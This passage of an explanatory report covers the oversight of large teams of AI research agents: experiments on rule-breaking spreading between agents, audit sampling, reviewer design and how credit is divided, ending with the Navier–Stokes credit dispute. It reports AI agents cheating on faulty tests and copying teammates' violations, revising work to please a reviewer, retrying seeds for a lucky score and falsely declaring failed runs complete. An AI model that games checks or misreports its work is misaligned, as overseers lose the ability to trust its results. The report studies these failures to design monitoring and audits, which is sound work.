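The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code could not pass it. Their instructions were not to cheat on the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In most of the team experiments, agents could also open a file containing their teammates' code. Code was automatically labeled as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected otherwise, so cheating was labeled as accepted and correct work as rejected.

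The table gives the main results. Its rows come from different experiments, so the safest comparisons are within a row.

| Agents | Broke the rule | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% | |
| Saw a teammate's accepted violation | 94% | 4% of those who saw only honest work |
| Saw a violation that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% | |
| Moved to a new problem after seeing an accepted violation | 70% | 32% of those who had seen an empty record |
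| Had a neighbour who broke the rule, in networks of 256 | 44% | 2% of those who had none |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 violations, so nearly all the agents in the third row copied work they knew a reviewer had rejected. Most agents also copied the violation when the automatic label was "rejected".

In teams, 33% of agents broke the rule in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents that worked alone and read that sentence, 30 of 68 broke the rule, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not read it. An overseer should therefore be careful about telling agents that passing a test is enough.

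Labeling a violation as accepted can lead agents to treat it as permitted. When agents saw in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share who copied the violation fell from 96% to 68%. Agents also often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying. But the record also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why so many copied even rejected violations. If both explanations are right, changing the label will help less than hiding the work.

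The network experiment tested how far one agent's violations could spread. Each agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that broke the rule every round and 64 that submitted honest work. In the first round after the planted violation, 11% of the other agents broke the rule, and three rounds later 30% did. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The habit had carried over in the experiment with an accepted violation, and the absence of labels in this one may explain the difference.

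Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that never copied a violation. In all 84 cases where it saw one accepted, it reported the faulty test. It was also the only Anthropic model in the experiments, so the result may not hold for other Anthropic models. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied violations from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An overseer should therefore test the exact model in a team, since neither good behaviour when working alone nor the developer's reputation reliably predicts how it will behave there.

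The rates will not apply to most research. Vaid planted the first violation in most of the experiments, so the experiments are better evidence of how violations spread than of how often they start. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, which left honest agents no way to succeed. Research agents face a similar problem when an overseer demands a score that no honest method can reach, but many tasks don't have this problem. Also, about 80% of the agents used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

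### What warnings achieved

Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. In one experiment, 54 of 84 agents copied an unlabelled violation, but only 18 of 84 did when an honest agent posted a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule. In another experiment, 82% of agents who were warned still broke the rule when the violation was marked as accepted in the record, compared with 20% when it was unlabelled.

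Repeating the warning also helped. When an unlabelled record contained one violation, 61 of 80 agents broke the rule without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after a second. In the networks, warnings kept violations to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

Where the warning appeared also mattered. When an honest agent put a warning note in the record, above its own code, 78 of 84 agents still copied an accepted violation, compared with 81 without the note. Agents may treat such a note as just another entry in the file. An overseer could give agents a separate channel for warnings and have the program show each warning to every agent before its next step.

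But a warning doesn't remove the bad example. Vaid cites a case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which some research agents reported cheating to the others in their group but had no tools to stop it from spreading. Agents need a way to freeze a suspect result until someone reviews it. To keep agents from blocking good work, the overseer can let the freeze lapse if the reviewer finds nothing wrong.

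### Does a lead contain errors?

A lead that checks each agent's work before passing it on could keep errors from spreading. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Its current version covers 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, with about the same computing budget for each structure.

| Structure | Error amplification | Tasks solved | Extra turns |
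|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 0% |
| Separate agents, outputs joined together | 17.2 | 37.0% | 58% |
| Agents that debate one another | 7.8 | 47.7% | 263% |
| Agents under a lead | 4.4 | 46.3% | 285% |
| Agents under a lead who also talk to one another | 5.1 | 45.2% | 515% |

The figure of 17.2 estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the record of each run. It does not mean that separate agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Separate agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, so the failure rate was only about 1.2 times as high. Teams with a lead failed about as often as single agents. In the researchers' statistical model, error amplification had no clear effect on performance once they accounted for the other measures of coordination.

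The separate agents did poorly because the program joined their outputs without comparing them, holding a vote or looking for mistakes. The result is therefore no argument against independent attempts when an overseer tests each one.

Breaking errors down by type gives better evidence that a lead can help. Single agents left out necessary information in 15.8–25.2% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The rate was 24.1% for agents working separately and 8.3% for agents under a lead. But letting agents under a lead also talk to each other raised the rate of misunderstood messages and conflicts over tasks from 1.8% to 12.4% of cases.

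Kim and colleagues mostly tested small teams of models that are now more than a year old, on tasks much shorter than a research project. Their results support putting a check between one agent's output and the next agent's input, but they don't show that the lead should do the checking. In a large team a lead would soon have too much to read, and any mistake it made could reach every agent below it. Several reviewers, each responsible for part of the work, would limit how far a mistake could spread.

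### What to record and what to hide

To trace an error, an overseer needs a record of what each result depends on. A Lean proof already identifies every theorem it uses. For an experiment, the record should include the datasets, the version of the code, the settings and any figures taken from other agents. The program that runs the agents can log which files each run opens, which is safer than asking agents to list their sources. Small gaps in the record add up. If it captures each link 95% of the time, it will capture all four links in a chain only 81% of the time.

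Each result also needs a status. A new result should start in quarantine, labelled unverified, and become verified only when it has passed its own checks and everything it depends on is verified. Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes tests that agents cannot see and so cannot easily target.

Quarantining a result doesn't have to delay other agents. Suppose a check takes two hours and 5% of results fail it. An agent that waits for the check always loses two hours, while one that goes ahead loses two hours of work in 5% of cases, an average of six minutes. Going ahead is therefore better if the overseer can find and discard the affected work later, but it is better to wait before an experiment that takes a week or uses up a rare sample.

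Agents can often use an unverified result without seeing how another agent produced it. On Prove2Me, for example, an agent can rely on a lemma without reading its proof. An overseer could do the same with code by letting agents run another agent's program but not read it until a reviewer approves it. This should make bad methods harder to copy, although it also delays the spread of good ones.

Work that a reviewer rejects for breaking a rule should be moved to an archive that only reviewers can open. Vaid suggests removing rejected work from the record but did not test it. The reason to remove it is that a third of the agents broke the rule after seeing violations, even though the reviewer had rejected almost all of those violations.

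Honest failures should stay visible, although seeing them can lead some agents to break rules. In one of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents broke the rule after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when the record was empty. Each failure should therefore come with an explanation. If the test is at fault, the overseer should repair it so that honest work can pass.

### Recalling everything downstream

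When someone finds an error, the program should immediately mark every result that depends on it as suspect, without waiting to learn how serious the error is. Suppose 12 results use a faulty lemma directly and another 40 depend on those 12. All 52 become suspect, but agents recheck only the 12 at first. If seven of those don't need the faulty part of the lemma, the overseer can restore the seven and everything that rests only on them. Agents then try to repair the other five, and the overseer withdraws whatever they can't repair, along with any later result that needs it.

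A recall should also cover the agents that read the faulty work. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a rule violation accepted broke the rule on a new problem in the same conversation. The rate was 39% among fresh agents given only the first agent's written notes, not much higher than the 32% among agents that had seen an empty record. Replacing exposed agents with fresh copies therefore seems worthwhile, but someone should check the notes first because they may still contain the false result.

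If agents copied a bad method, following dependencies will not find every case, because the method can appear in results that don't depend on the first one. Reviewers should search the rest of the record for it, starting with agents that had opened the faulty work. They can identify those agents from the log of which files each agent read, even before anyone has traced the failure to one agent.

If withdrawn results have already left the project, the overseer can publish a list of them and everything known to depend on them, and write to people who have used them. Avenell and colleagues' experience suggests that few will act on such a message, which is a good reason to keep unverified results inside the project.

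An overseer can rehearse a recall, as food companies do. The overseer picks a sound result, pretends it is wrong, and has the program list everything that depends on it. A separate agent makes its own list by reading the files. If a result appears only on the agent's list, the program may be missing a link, which the overseer can add before a real recall.

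## Auditing more output than people can read

In a few weeks, the Purdue agents produced material for 45 potential papers and eight proposed experimental programmes. The papers cover five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, and the experiments concern catalysis. Twenty-two of the papers are complete drafts, and the rest exist as notes or as parts of one long summary document. At three working days per item, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to check all 53. Gusev and Bernal Neira think the true figure is probably higher, because three days is short for a careful check of a full draft.

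They have checked part of the material and found no major scientific error, but they point out that this does not establish how much of the unread material is sound. They don't claim that everything is correct or new, and they have not confirmed that the Lean statements match the claims in the drafts. They expect the drafts to do about as well as a batch of human submissions, some of which would need major revision or fail, but they don't present this as a finding.

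A larger budget makes the problem worse. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that takes a published machine-learning method, looks for its weaknesses, tests improvements and writes a paper. It improved on the published method in 86 of 107 cases and wrote a paper on each improvement. AI reviewers scored all 86 papers. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, nine people scored 33 of them and judged them on a par with accepted papers written by humans. The other 53 have only the AI reviewers' scores.

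### What organisations do when they are swamped

People with too much to read tend to choose what they already know. Piezunka and Dahlander (2015), in *Distant search, narrow attention*, studied how 922 organisations responded to 105,127 suggestions from outsiders. Asking outsiders is a way to find unfamiliar ideas, but the organisations were more likely to pay attention to familiar ones. This preference grew stronger as the number of suggestions increased.

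In INSEAD Knowledge's *Crowdsourcing Is Not a Numbers Game*, Piezunka compares organisations that receive many suggestions to someone who returns from holiday to a full inbox and answers the easiest emails first. Many organisations also feel pressure to act on a fixed percentage of suggestions, which favours those that need little work. Piezunka recommends aiming for 100 ideas from very different people instead of 10,000 from anyone.

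An overseer who skims 200 reports and reads the ten most promising will probably make the same mistake, and may miss the unusual results that justified running so many agents. The overseer can easily guard against this by having a program choose some of the reports at random.

Conferences have started to ration submissions. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. Its programme committee has 99 members, so each member would have to read about 17 papers even if every paper had only one reader.

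STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the conference adopted new rules because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may now submit at most five papers, which are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it.

Authors also have to record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes about the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, an author has to appear on screen and give the talk themselves. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, so the committee may review fewer than 1,665 papers.

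The machine-learning conference ICLR faces a larger influx, with 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 a year earlier, according to STOC. ICLR limits each author to 20 papers, or to one if they have never published at a major conference in the field. It is too early to tell how well such limits work. STOC calls its own rules experiments and will not announce its decisions until February 2027.

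Submission limits carry over easily to agents. An overseer can tell each team to submit only its five best results, then read a few of the others to see whether the team chose well. The talk carries over less well, because an agent can write a fluent explanation of a wrong result. It is better to give the explanation to a fresh agent and see whether it can rebuild the result, much as Bertran and colleagues did with winning methods. The talk is still a good test for the overseer, who should not put their name on a paper they could not explain for 20 minutes.

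### How many errors reviewers find

Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that a system that depends on human approval would fill up with sign-offs on work nobody had reviewed, because outsiders can't tell whether a signature reflects a real review. Even real reviews can miss most errors. The medical journal *BMJ* tested reviewers with three papers on clinical trials, each with nine major errors added. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* says the journal asked 607 reviewers to take part. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that more than 400 people reviewed each paper and found, on average, 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine errors.

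Training peer reviewers did little to improve their work. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found that training did not affect the quality of their reports, although results varied widely between trials. In the one trial that recorded time, reviewers spent a little under two hours on a manuscript. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* mentions a self-taught course that made reviewers slightly better at spotting errors, but the improvement was gone after six months.

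AI reviewers can do much better on planted errors, although these tests used different papers and errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. For the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Combining the systems' reports could also create a lot of extra work, because they may contain many false alarms, which Litvak did not count.

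The choice of AI reviewer strongly affects how many errors an audit catches. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a system named Skepthical caught about 71% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public tool, caught 40.7%. Two open-weight models tuned to review machine-learning papers caught less than 3%, even on machine-learning papers.

A reviewer's approval also becomes less informative when agents revise their work to satisfy that reviewer. ScientistTwo revises its drafts in response to an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer. Nam and colleagues compared ScholarPeer's verdicts on 49 problems with those of the Stanford reviewer, which was not used in the revisions.

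| Rounds of revision | ScholarPeer accepts | Stanford reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 49% |
| 1 | 80% | 73% |
| 2 | 94% | 69% |

The first round seems to have improved the papers, because both reviewers accepted many more of them afterward. The second round raised ScholarPeer's acceptance rate again, but the Stanford reviewer's showed no visible gain. An overseer should therefore keep at least one reviewer whose comments the agents never see.

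### Checking a random sample

Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend that experts check a random sample of the claims that agents have accepted and publish the error rate. Factories have long used sampling to check the quality of goods when there are too many to inspect individually.

Suppose a share *p* of the results contain an error. The chance that *n* randomly chosen results are all sound is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the auditor finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

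*p*<sub>max</sub> = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

The table gives this limit, along with the limits when the auditor finds one or two errors.

| Results checked | No errors found | One error found | Two errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 51% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

If a reviewer checks ten sampled results and finds no errors, a quarter of the whole could still be wrong. Sixty checks without an error lower that limit to about 5%, and 300 lower it to 1%. These figures hold whether the agents produced 10,000 results or a million, so sampling is especially useful for very large runs. At two hours each, 60 checks take one person three weeks.

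Sampling helps less with a small number of long papers. Reading ten of the 45 Purdue papers would take 30 working days at three days each. If all ten were sound, up to ten of the other 35 could still contain a major error. Sampling smaller units, such as lemmas or single experiments, is more efficient. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest presenting agents' work as separate claims, each with a list of what has and has not passed a check, which would make such sampling easier. Claims from the same paper often depend on the same assumption, so sampling one claim from each of 60 papers is better than sampling ten from each of six.

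The limits also assume that the auditor notices every error in the sample. If an auditor notices only 30% of errors, like the *BMJ* reviewers, sixty apparently clean results may rule out only error rates above about 16% (4.9% divided by 0.3). The overseer can estimate what share of errors an auditor misses by adding results with planted errors to the sample.

A program should draw the sample after the agents have finished, so that nobody can take extra care over the results an auditor will read. The overseer should also decide beforehand what counts as an error, and give a false theorem more weight than a misprint, because it is tempting to call a mistake minor after finding it.

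An audit of bad work can end early. If a fifth of the results are wrong, the auditor will find the second error after ten checks on average, and the overseer may decide to send everything back. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention sequential designs, which still give a statistical guarantee when the auditor decides after each check whether to continue. The stopping rule has to be in place before the audit starts. An auditor who finds an error and keeps adding results until the rate looks acceptable can't use the limits in the table.

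### Sampling by stakes

A random sample measures the error rate but finds only a few of the errors. If 5% of 1,000 results are wrong, checking 60 of them will turn up about three of the 50 errors. Missing the rest is acceptable for results that nobody will use soon, but not for a result that the overseer is about to publish or that many other results depend on.

It therefore makes sense to check all the important results and a random sample of the rest. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 results are important and the overseer has time for 100 checks. A simple random sample of 100 would include only about four of the important results. Checking all 40 leaves 60 checks for the other 960. If the overseer finds three errors among the 40 and none among the 60, they can correct the three, and the other 960 results probably contain no more than 47 errors.

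The overseer should report the two groups separately. Important results make up 40% of the checks but only 4% of the set, so finding three errors in 100 checks does not mean that the whole set has a 3% error rate.

Gusev and Bernal Neira report that some software teams already work this way, reviewing only the changes they consider risky and leaving the rest to tests and AI agents. The danger is that a person or an agent will label a risky change as safe. The random sample of supposedly unimportant results also helps catch these mistakes, because the auditor can check the label as well as the result.

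### Repeating the audit

An audit measures a particular combination of model, instructions and tools. Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend repeating it whenever the model changes, because a new model may make fewer errors overall but introduce new kinds. The same applies when the agents move to another field.

The repeat needs a large enough sample. If a new model gets 10% of its results wrong, a sample of ten will contain no errors 35% of the time, so the overseer could easily miss the problem. A sample of 60 will contain no errors only 0.2% of the time.

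If the new model reviews results instead of producing them, the overseer can first test it on old results whose faults are already known. This takes little human time, but the test becomes unreliable if those results were published and the model saw them in training, so some test cases should stay private.

Gusev and Bernal Neira would use audits to decide whether agents or people review results. Agents could take over reviewing a given kind of result once audits in that field show that they judge it at least as accurately as people do. People would take the reviewing back if a later audit showed otherwise. For questions with no known right answer, such as whether a result is important, the overseer can only compare the agents' judgments with what happens later, for example whether other researchers use the result.

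### Estimating what two reviewers missed

When two reviewers read the same material separately, their lists show roughly how many errors both of them missed. Suppose the first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors. If they also found half of all the errors, their 15 imply a total of 30. The two lists contain 25 different errors, so about five remain unseen. In general, the estimated total is

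*a* × *b* / *m*,

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of errors that the two reviewers found and *m* is the number on both lists. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough, and the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to about 36.

The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to find the same easy errors. Suppose a set of results contains 20 easy errors and 20 hard ones, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each easy error and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Each reviewer finds about 20 errors, and about 16 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 24, which is almost exactly how many different errors the two have found, so they appear to have found everything even though about 16 errors remain.

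AI reviewers are especially likely to mislead an overseer in this way because they tend to miss the same things, as panels of AI judges do. Litvak's seven omissions are the extreme case. They were on none of the AI systems' lists, so comparing the lists could not have revealed them.

Pairing a person with an agent should make the estimate more realistic. But if one reviewer checks only the statistics and the other only the literature, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be much too high. False alarms also inflate it, because two reviewers rarely raise the same one. Someone should therefore confirm every reported error before doing the calculation. If both reviewers have looked for every kind of error and are at all alike, the overseer should treat the estimate as a minimum.

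### Auditing how agents reached their results

A finished paper may not show that agents tried 200 versions and reported only the best, or that they changed the test halfway through. An agent's account of the run isn't enough either. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test on 97 scientific workflows, in which three quarters of failed Claude Code runs ended with a message that the work was complete. The models in that test are no longer the newest, but an overseer should still check such messages against the files.

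Papers can also misdescribe what the code does. Nam and colleagues checked 50 papers from a version of ScientistTwo that had no agents to correct such faults. Rerunning the code reproduced every reported score, but in 11 papers the description of the method did not match the code, and 19 of 1,840 references failed a check for invented sources. After the researchers added agents to fix these faults, all 49 papers in the final set passed. This is unsurprising because the new agents targeted the faults that the audit looked for.

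Good writing makes such faults harder to notice. In *ScientistOne* (2026), an AI reviewer consistently gave papers from several automated research systems their highest marks for clarity and their lowest for soundness.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to describe three ways of overseeing agents. People can set an agent's task and permissions before it starts, watch for serious failures while it works, and reconstruct what happened afterwards. The researchers consider all three necessary but limited. For example, an audit can't bring back a deleted file, and nobody can watch a thousand agents at once. Permissions should therefore rule out irreversible damage, and automatic alarms should cover failures that could waste the whole run.

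A program can go through the log of every result, count how many versions the agent tried, and flag any agent that opened the test data or edited the scoring program. If an agent's last dozen submissions differ only in their random seed, it has probably stopped doing research and is waiting for a lucky score. People need to read full logs only for flagged results and a random sample of the others. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that automated checkers with access to execution logs caught nearly all planted failures in running the code but fewer mismatches between the code and the paper, so people's time is better spent on those mismatches.

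An overseer can also copy an agent partway through a run and ask the copy what it is trying to achieve, while the original carries on undisturbed. The answer may be false, so it is most useful when checked against the log. If the copy describes a hypothesis but the original has submitted almost the same code ten times, someone should look more closely.

*Human-Guided Agentic Research* reports, informally and without measurements, that researchers already have trouble managing just a handful of agents and fail to notice when the agents cheat on a metric. Part of the difficulty is that agents' notes can fill up with private abbreviations during a long run. The overseer can ask for short reports in plain language that always cover the question, what the agent tried, what failed, what it assumed and what remains unchecked.

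Dashboards can help a person see patterns across many reports. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) demonstrates one on 103 papers from FARS, an automated research system. The dashboard places papers on similar subjects close together on a map, colours them by review score and makes the more novel ones larger. Other views show which weaknesses reviewers mention most, which tend to occur together, and how weaknesses and research topics change over time.

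The dashboard doesn't check whether a paper's claims are true, and its review scores distinguish poorly between papers because about three quarters of the scores fall between 5 and 6 out of 10. The scores come from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which missed more than half of the errors planted in astrophysics papers. It may do better on other subjects, but a paper with a serious error could easily look ordinary on the map. An overseer who uses the dashboard to decide what to read should also read some papers chosen at random.

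The recurring weaknesses are probably more useful to an overseer than the scores. Pal and Mueller used a language model to extract criticisms from the reviews, then checked them by hand. Low-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons with existing methods, missing related work and too little statistical testing. When the same fault appears in dozens of papers, the overseer can correct the agents' instructions once instead of sending back each paper.

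## Assigning credit and blame

When a run produces an important result, good or bad, people ask who was responsible. The answer can depend on whether they want to reward those who helped, repair what went wrong, or decide who has to answer for harm. Suppose one agent records a drug dose in milligrams, other agents read the figure as grams, and the overseer publishes the resulting recommendation unchecked. To repair the run, someone should correct the file and make every agent state its units. Patients who followed the recommendation have a complaint against the overseer, who chose to publish it. A technician who noticed the impossible dose deserves a reward, although the paper doesn't name them.

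### Why sharing a reward weakens effort

The economist Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that a team cannot give all its members full incentives if it simply divides its earnings among them. Suppose ten researchers split their income equally, and an extra day's work would cost one of them $300 in lost time and add $1,000 to the total. This researcher would receive only $100 of the $1,000, so it makes sense to stay at home. All ten face the same choice, and if they all stay at home, each ends up $700 worse off than if they had all worked.

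Unequal shares don't solve the problem. Let *s*<sub>*i*</sub> be the part of each extra dollar that goes to member *i*. Members weigh the full benefit of their work only if

*s*<sub>1</sub> = *s*<sub>2</sub> = … = *s*<sub>*n*</sub> = 1,

but a team that divides exactly what it earns must have

*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub> = 1.

With two or more members, the two conditions cannot both hold. Holmström proposes bringing in an outsider who pays the team only if it reaches a target and otherwise keeps the income. Anyone who slacks off then risks losing their whole share. This works when people can predict what full effort will produce, which they rarely can in research.

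The result matters less for agents, because an agent doesn't decide how hard to work by calculating its share of a prize. But a related problem arises when a developer trains agents on a team's overall score, because it is hard to tell from the score which agent's actions helped.

Holmström's problem still applies to the people and firms that run agents. A mathematician who posts a half-finished idea gives everyone a better chance of solving the problem but may get little of the credit. A company that publishes its agents' logs helps its rivals as well as other researchers. Scientific credit is easier to share than money, because three co-authors can each list the same paper in full. But hiring committees know this and discount papers with many authors.

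Gusev and Bernal Neira worry that agents may also reduce the total reward available to scientists, who they say are motivated by solving puzzles, recognition and money. Recognition means less when anyone with a subscription could have produced the result, and a puzzle that a machine has already solved may not satisfy anyone. They conclude that institutions should judge researchers by whether their results are correct, new and useful, rather than by how many papers they publish.

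### Dividing the credit for one proof

Even with a full log, it can be hard to say how much each agent contributed. Suppose agents A and B both find the same lemma, and agent C uses it to complete a proof. An obvious test of an agent's contribution is whether the others would have succeeded without it. This test gives A and B zero credit, because the team would still have the lemma if either one were removed, even though the proof needs that lemma.

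In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a method that avoids this. It supposes that the agents join the team one at a time, and gives the credit to the one whose arrival makes the proof possible. Each agent's share is its average credit over every possible order of joining.

| Order of joining | Agent who makes the proof possible |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
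| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C gets the credit in four of the six orders, and A and B each get it in one. C's Shapley value is therefore two thirds, and A and B have one sixth each.

The division depends on how many agents found the lemma. If only A had found it, A and C would each have got half. If ten agents had found it, C would have got 10/11 and each finder 1/110. Stopping all ten finders would still stop the proof, so their small shares don't mean that finding lemmas is a waste of time. The Shapley value is more useful for spotting that the task needed fewer than ten finders.

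The Shapley value also ignores who was first. If A found the lemma on Monday and B found it again on Friday, mathematicians would normally credit A, but the Shapley value gives them equal credit. This may suit an overseer deciding which kinds of agent to run next time, but it would be a poor way to settle a dispute between people.

The exact calculation soon becomes impossible as the number of agents grows. Three agents can form eight teams, counting the empty one, but a thousand can form 2<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>301</sup>. An overseer can estimate the values from a random sample of orders. If adding an agent never makes a proof fail, about ten tests are enough to find the decisive agent in an order of 1,000. Testing the first 500 agents shows which half contains the decisive one, and each further test halves the remaining candidates.

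A sample of 1,000 orders would therefore take about 10,000 tests. It would measure an agent's 10% share to within about two percentage points, but it might miss an agent with a 0.1% share entirely. If each test meant rerunning the team for an hour, the tests would take more than a year.

Two shortcuts make the method practical. The overseer can divide the credit among ten groups, which takes at most 1,024 tests. Or a program can use a list of what each result depends on to check whether the results from a given set of agents form a complete proof. This takes seconds and needs no reruns, but it misses ideas that agents shared in messages, like the packing rule that one of Park and colleagues' agents proposed and a teammate used to set a record. It also can't show whether another agent would have found a given lemma a day later.

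### How human groups have shared credit

Large human collaborations have mostly avoided calculating each person's share of the credit. The first Polymath paper appeared under the name D. H. J. Polymath. The initials stand for density Hales–Jewett, the theorem the paper proved. Participants therefore did not have to argue about whose names to list or in what order. The dated blog comments remained public, so anyone could see who had suggested what. But a hiring committee is unlikely to read hundreds of comments to find out what a young mathematician contributed, so a shared pseudonym is worst for the people who most need credit.

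Particle physicists took the opposite approach and listed everyone as an author. A joint ATLAS and CMS paper on the mass of the Higgs boson in 2015 had 5,154 authors, whose names and institutions filled 24 of its 33 pages. The historian Peter Galison described in *The Collective Author* (2003) how such collaborations wrote rules on who could sign a paper and how the group would approve it. The rules recognise people who built or ran the detector, because there would be no data without them.

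A list that long gives outsiders little idea of what any one person did. When Jeremy Birnholtz interviewed physicists at CERN for *What Does It Mean to Be an Author?* (2006), he found that they judged colleagues by other signs, such as personal reputation and recommendations. This favours people who are well known inside the collaboration. A signature can still show support for a result, though, and the members of OPERA who wanted more checks on the faster-than-light neutrinos withheld theirs.

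Many journals now ask authors to state their roles. The most common scheme, CRediT, lists 14 roles, including software, data curation and writing the original draft. These statements distinguish the person who wrote the code from the one who raised the money, but they don't show how important each contribution was or which result it led to. If agents A, B and C were people, all three might appear under "formal analysis", and readers couldn't tell that two of them had done the same work.

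Role lists also depend on honesty. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an experiment in which only about a fifth of the people who had written with a language model mentioned it. In thirteen other experiments, people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than people who said nothing. Gusev and Bernal Neira think no rule requiring proof of human contribution could be enforced, because anyone can rewrite a model's output in their own words. They would rather remove the penalty for disclosure, so that a statement of how a result was produced helps readers know which errors to look for.

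Naming the model and its version in the description of methods is more useful than listing agents as authors, because an agent can't use the credit or answer for a mistake. The author list is better kept for people who accept responsibility.

### Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof led to a dispute over credit before most mathematicians had read it. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing a way to make idealised fluids break down by applying an external force, but their forces were irregular, and the Millennium Prize problem requires a smooth one. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, spent about a year extending the approach with AI models, in what they describe as a personal collaboration. In August they obtained a breakdown with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.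 They published the result the day before OpenAI announced its proof.

Buckmaster says OpenAI started its run after word of the pair's progress had reached the company. The two had also been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer. He says he doesn't know whether it did and is not accusing anyone.

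OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted the run. It says it heard on September 1 that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, decided to try its new model on all the open ones, and realised only later that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and it recognises their priority on the Euler result.

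OpenAI changed its position on training data. On September 8, the company said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule it out. The next evening, Smithsonian Magazine reports, the company said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not the earlier part of the project.

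Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. Its agents solved a different version of the Euler problem, with no external force, and the company says the proofs differ significantly. It had also given separate groups of agents each of the four official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, two of which allow an external force, so the agents didn't need a tip to try a version with force. But neither point settles whether the pair's data affected training. By OpenAI's account, the rumour also affected which problems the company tried. That is a real advantage, because researchers work differently on a problem they believe someone has just solved.

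The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI offered. In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. Bubeck says he never asked to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work. By his account, they were discussing whether Buckmaster could be lead author on a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and Bubeck thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. The conversations were private, and nobody independent has examined them.

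There is more agreement about the earlier work. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. The Shapley example suggests why they might deserve most of the credit. If both teams needed the earlier approach and either could have finished the proof, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa would together get two thirds, and each team would get one sixth. That assumes Buckmaster and Alpöge would have reached Navier–Stokes on their own, which nobody can know.

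Martínez-Zoroa responded that "we need to rethink how recognition is awarded", as quoted in the headline of *Murcia mathematician behind one of the Millennium Prize problems* (García Bastida, 2026).

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prize, has a rule for this situation. As theHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on the social network Mathstodon, pointed out, the institute pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights published earlier. It can mention the earlier work in the prize citation or recommend that the author of that work share the award. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) calls the process of assigning credit "deliberately unhurried". Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) reports that the institute will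 not validate the solution for at least two years.

### Yang–Mills

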